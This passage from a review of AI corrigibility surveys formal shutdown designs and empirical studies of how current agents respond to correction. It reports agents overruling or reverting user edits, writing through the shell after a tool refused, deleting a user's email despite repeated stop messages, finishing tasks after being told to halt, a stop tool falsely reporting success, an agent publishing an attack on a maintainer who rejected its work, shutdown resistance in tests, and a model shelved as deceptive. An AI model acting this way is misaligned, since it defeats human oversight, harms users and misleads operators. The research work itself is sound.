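Potham and Harms think the goal of being correctable could reinforce itself, because an agent with that goal has a reason to become more correctable. This is close to Christiano's idea that corrigibility is an attractor. Potham and Harms propose experiments on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but report none.

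In Potham and Harms's training examples, an agent fails if it donates usable food after its principal told it to throw everything away, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's control. It also fails if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The design therefore depends heavily on who the principal is. Potham and Harms call for certified principals, legal liability, and technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. The technical limits are sensible, but with them the complete system no longer has correction as its only aim.

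### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A stop command is useful only if people give it at the right time and stopping is safe. Carey and Everitt combine these conditions in a property they call shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- Obedience: the agent and any helpers shut down whenever the person tells them to.
- Vigilance: the person gives the order whenever, on the information they have, carrying on would be worse than stopping.
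- Caution: stopping the agent does no harm on average, compared with a neutral outcome.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the person can expect to be no worse off than under the neutral outcome. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person orders a stop and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, carrying on is at least as good as stopping, so the overall result is at least as good as always stopping, which caution makes safe.

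Each condition was missing in one of the engineering cases. The Reddit case lacked obedience. The Nagoya case lacked vigilance, because the crew had too little information. The Ethiopian 302 case lacked caution, because stopping MCAS wasn't enough to make the aircraft safe.

Vigilance is the hardest condition to build in, because it depends on the person as well as the agent. An agent could meet all three conditions with an attentive supervisor and fail with a tired one. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that requires all three, but point out that it needs to know what people value, and an agent that knew this would need instructions much less. The conditions also allow some manipulation. An agent that cured cancer could still meet them while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as those people were better off overall.

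Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are separate properties. An agent can accept every correction and still do harm if nobody notices in time, or ignore corrections and happen to do good. Carey and Everitt still see an advantage in obedience. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user asks, but correctly works out when it should shut down. That serves the user well until they change their mind and simply want the chatbot to obey.

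The table compares the designs on the conditions that matter most for shutdown:

| Design | Stops when told | Gains nothing by preventing or causing a stop | Keeps the stop working, including in helpers | Keeps people informed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | If the stop still works | Yes | No | No | The agent can still obey when the order comes |
| Causal indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | At least one plan leaves the agent able to obey |
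| Holtman's safety layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required | Nothing in the environment can break the layer |
| Safe interruptibility | Increasingly often | Yes | No | No | The stop acts through the agent's own choices, and the agent keeps exploring |
| Off-switch game | If it trusts the person's judgement | On the same condition | On the same condition | If it expects this to help | The agent has the right idea of what people might value |
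| Incomplete preferences | Not guaranteed | If interfering costs something | Not guaranteed | No | Training removes the preference, and it stays removed |
| Corrigibility transformation | Yes | If interfering costs something | Helpers only, in the extended version | No | The agent predicts its original score well |
| Nayebi's ranked objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes | It can't lie but can stay silent | The agent's estimates of all five scores are accurate |
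| Correction as the only goal | Intended | Intended | Intended | Intended | Training can produce this goal, and the principal is trustworthy |

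## How current AI agents respond to correction

The AI agents people use today are simpler than most of those designs. Each consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called a harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) explains that the model only writes text. The harness passes it the user's request, then runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, repeating this until the work is finished. A user can therefore correct an agent either by sending the model a message or by giving the harness a command, and the results can be very different.

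### Agents that undo people's changes

Coding agents create a problem very similar to the GitOps one. Many start each session by reading an instruction file that records a team's conventions, and these files go out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the working code used another. For example, the file might specify printed messages when the code wrote everything to a log. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project.

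The agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those. Like Argo CD, Codex CLI restored the recorded state without finding out whether the team had moved away from it on purpose.

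Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness, which presents the file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that hidden commands in a web page can't take over the agent. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's settings giving existing code precedence over documentation, the agents followed the code in 91% of choices instead of 4%, and the rewrites stopped.

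The sentence could cause the opposite problem, though. In all 40 projects the file was out of date, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the code is wrong and somebody has just corrected the file. Correcting the record is the standard way to make a fix last under GitOps, and an agent with this sentence in its settings might ignore the correction.

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied edits people make while an agent is working. Users had changed the code in 59% of the recorded sessions the researchers examined. In the experiment, nine models each tried to fix bugs while a simulated user changed the code and sent a message about the change. If a model removed the change, the user could restore it, making up to three attempts in all. The changes were deliberately wrong, so a model that left them in place would fail.

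The average success rate on 200 tasks fell from about 74% to 67% when the user's edits introduced faulty code. Harmless edits made almost no difference in a separate test with seven of the models, so the interruption itself wasn't the main problem. The researchers examined runs in which a model failed a task it had solved without the edits, and found that it had kept the user's faulty code in 63% of them.

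This benchmark rewards models for overruling the user. GPT 5.5 reversed or replaced the user's last edit in 90% of sampled runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 80%. These two models also lost the least performance. Overruling the user makes sense if they asked for a bug fix and then accidentally broke the fix, but it would be a bad habit if the edit were a real correction. A sensible colleague would ask which it was, but the benchmark gives no credit for asking because it scores only whether the final code passes the tests. Tan and colleagues suggest training agents on a mixture of helpful, ambiguous and mistaken edits, so that they neither accept nor revert every change automatically.

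*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports that agents sharing a codebase often mistook another agent's edits for a failed attempt at their own task. Kubernetes reduces this confusion by recording who manages each field, but ordinary source files don't carry that information.

Harnesses provide some protection against accidental overwriting. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested what happens when somebody changes a file after an agent has read it. Claude Code's file-writing tool refused to overwrite the newer version, but those of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did not. In all three, a shell command could still overwrite it. Even so, the model used in the tests kept the other person's edit in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by adding to it.

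The same model was less careful when a tool refused a request. Gemini CLI's file tool wouldn't write outside the project folder, but the model wrote the file there through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. This is much like the database agent looking for another way in after a "permission denied" message. The model showed no sign of trying to defeat anyone, but somebody who relied on the refusal to prevent the write would have been mistaken.

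### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted that an AI agent had started deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

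Yue thinks the difference was due to the size of her real inbox. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue's instruction to wait was in the older part, and she says the agent lost that instruction.

Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot. She told the agent not to do that at 6:01 p.m. and told it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept running commands to delete email. She then ran to the computer and shut down the processes there.

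OpenClaw did have a stop command, but it was particular about wording. The code change OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the program had previously aborted a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words, such as "stop" or "abort". The change added more phrases, and OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists others. The table shows whether each version would recognise Yue's messages as a command to stop:

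| Message | Before the change | After the change | Current list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | No | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes | Yes |

The developers' note doesn't mention Yue, but two of the phrases they added match her messages word for word. Her copy probably had the earlier, shorter list, so a message containing only the word "stop" would have worked. By default, OpenClaw now passes any unrecognised message to the model at its next step, while the run continues. If her copy did the same, Yue's attempts to stop the program only gave the model more text to process.

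The longer list helps, but a frightened user can still type something that isn't on it. OpenClaw also advises users to stop a background process by asking the agent to end it, which is weak because part of the off switch then depends on the agent.

Reports disagree about how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox, Windows Central mentions hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The explanation comes almost entirely from Yue. She added that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

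Her explanation is plausible, because compaction also loses instructions in controlled tests. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models in sessions that began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of routine work, the models received a request that would break the rule. They never broke it when they could see the full history, but they broke it 30% of the time after one compaction. No model broke a rule that had survived in the summary.

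The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. On five of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time after reading its own summaries but 53% after reading DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and violations were less common with longer ones, so the 30% rate won't necessarily hold for every agent.

The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing request from the user, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and not at all when it was in the system message, which the harness did not summarise. After the incident, Yue's agent apologised and wrote a hard rule into its memory to get approval first. Whether this would help depends on whether the harness reloads the rule after each compaction. Chen's remedy copies the rules back word for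 word after each compaction, and it cut violations to zero in the main tests. It adds only about 47 tokens, the word fragments that models read.

Yue's instruction was like a new setting on a thermostat whose schedule restores 20 °C at six every morning. The instruction worked until the system rebuilt its target from another source. Her later messages failed because she had no working stop control within reach. Both faults can occur without the agent foreseeing her objections or trying to get around them.

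### Stopping the model and stopping the program

A more systematic test suggests that Yue's difficulty wasn't unusual. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents check the health of a server and told them to halt partway through. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, didn't stop in any of 40 trials. When the halt message appeared in the output of a command, they never mentioned it. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but finished the remaining checks first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, even though the message was in the command output.

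Munirathinam then tested six models on a simulated task. They stopped when asked in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. In another 120 trials, the harness checked for the halt message and ended the run when it appeared. This necessarily worked every time, because the model never got another turn. The harness didn't stop any of the 60 runs that had no halt message.

Ignoring a halt message in command output isn't always a mistake, since an attacker could put one there, and the training Xu and Wu describe teaches models to be wary of such text. A model that acknowledges a halt in the conversation and carries on is harder to defend. Even so, the models did nothing to disable the stop or to influence the person using it. They finished the job and mentioned the request afterwards. An operator might find that just as infuriating, but could prevent it with a stop in the harness.

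Stopping the harness doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started. In Joshi's own program, Crewroom, the screen immediately reported a stop in all three trials, but a 30-second command ran to completion each time. Li and colleagues found a similar fault in Claude Code. Its stop tool reported success and removed the task from the list, but the process kept running in all five trials. Codex CLI stopped its tasks properly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping them. A false report of success is worse than an error message because the user has no reason to keep trying. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that if the harness can't stop the work, people can still revoke the agent's credentials, close its account or cut its connection.

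A user may also want to redirect an agent and let it carry on. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks on realistic websites, such as a shop and a map. About 60% of the way through, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, while the other five models completed between 23% and 44%.

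Many of these failures probably had more to do with the difficulty of the tasks than with the interruption. With added requirements, each model failed only one to five of the 165 tasks that it had completed without the update. The models did most of their adapting in the first ten actions after the message, so an agent that still ignores a correction after that may well need to be stopped.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested five families of models by interrupting their reasoning, either cutting it short or changing the information they were working from. It found that models that did well on a fixed problem didn't necessarily cope with these interruptions.

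### Evidence of deliberate resistance

The clearest signs of deliberate resistance still come from controlled shutdown tests, and they depend heavily on how the prompt is written. Changing the prompt nearly eliminated the behaviour in Google DeepMind's and Hudson's experiments. *The Law of Stop* notes that in another study, moving the command to allow shutdown into the system prompt made models more likely to resist. The behaviour is real, but we wouldn't expect an agent with a settled aim of staying on to be so sensitive to the prompt.

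There is much less evidence from everyday use. The closest case in Willison's collection also involved OpenClaw. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the proposal. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice. Shambaugh considered this an attempt to get code accepted by attacking his reputation.

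If the agent did this on its own, it went further than any autopilot or trading program could, because it put pressure on the person who had corrected it. But Willison points out that a user could easily have prompted it to write the post. Shambaugh was entitled to reject the agent's work, but he wasn't its operator. The agent also published an apology afterwards. The incident is a good reason to take this kind of pressure seriously, but it is poor evidence of how often agents apply it unprompted.

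Developers can also find such problems before release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

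In this case, keeping to authorised tasks was in effect a condition of release. That is a significant step, because delaying a model costs money and a model that exceeds its instructions may still be very good at its work. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it. Without published figures for how often the model went beyond its authorised tasks, outsiders can't tell how strict the condition was. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

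### What developers and lawmakers ask for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a description of how their models should behave, and all three give human control a central place.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, generally puts supporting human oversight ahead of Claude's other values during the current period of AI development. Claude may object to a correction and decline to help with something it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid being corrected or shut down. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it. This approach is close to Soares and colleagues' idea of corrigibility.

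OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. The new version, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is founded on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries and under human oversight. Instructions are usually the best guide to that intent, but the model has to use judgement where they don't cover a situation. An agent that did this well would have understood "Do not do that" without a list of approved phrases.

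Microsoft's draft is the most direct about stopping. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under this code, the model in Gemini CLI should have given up when the file tool blocked it, and the OpenAI models should have left the server check unfinished. At publication, however, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

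The three differ mainly in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Microsoft's rule is easier to test, because an observer can check whether an agent worked around a refusal. OpenAI's approach should work better in situations that no rule covers, but it is harder to tell when a model has broken it. None of the three would be enough to protect Yue's inbox, because a model could follow any of them and still delete her email if the harness had dropped the instruction to wait.

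Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies its requirement to the system as a whole. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because the cutout switches on Ethiopian 302 stopped MCAS but still left the crew in serious danger.

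The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Trading firms in the EU, by comparison, already need a kill switch. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so an agent that organizes someone's email would normally fall outside it.

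### Whether training produces the behaviour

Writing down what a model should do is much easier than training it to do so in unfamiliar situations. Two Anthropic publications give different impressions of how well such training works.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports that some training carries over to situations quite different from those it covered. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

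*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) sets out plans for Anthropic's research into the inner workings of models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two can be reconciled. Kutasov et al. also found that the most obvious kind of training, practising on the test, generalised poorly. They showed that better methods exist, while Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out. The experiment compared training methods directly, so it is stronger evidence for its specific claim, but Lindsey's judgement is a better guide to what an operator should expect from a model whose training they can't inspect.

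Neither shows whether a model will stop when told to. A model can give excellent advice about a dilemma and still finish a server check after being told to halt, because giving advice and stopping are different behaviours. Munirathinam's results suggest that models can differ greatly in this respect, but they can't show whether training aimed at accepting correction caused the difference. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models in different ways, then interrupt them during kinds of work not included in the training.
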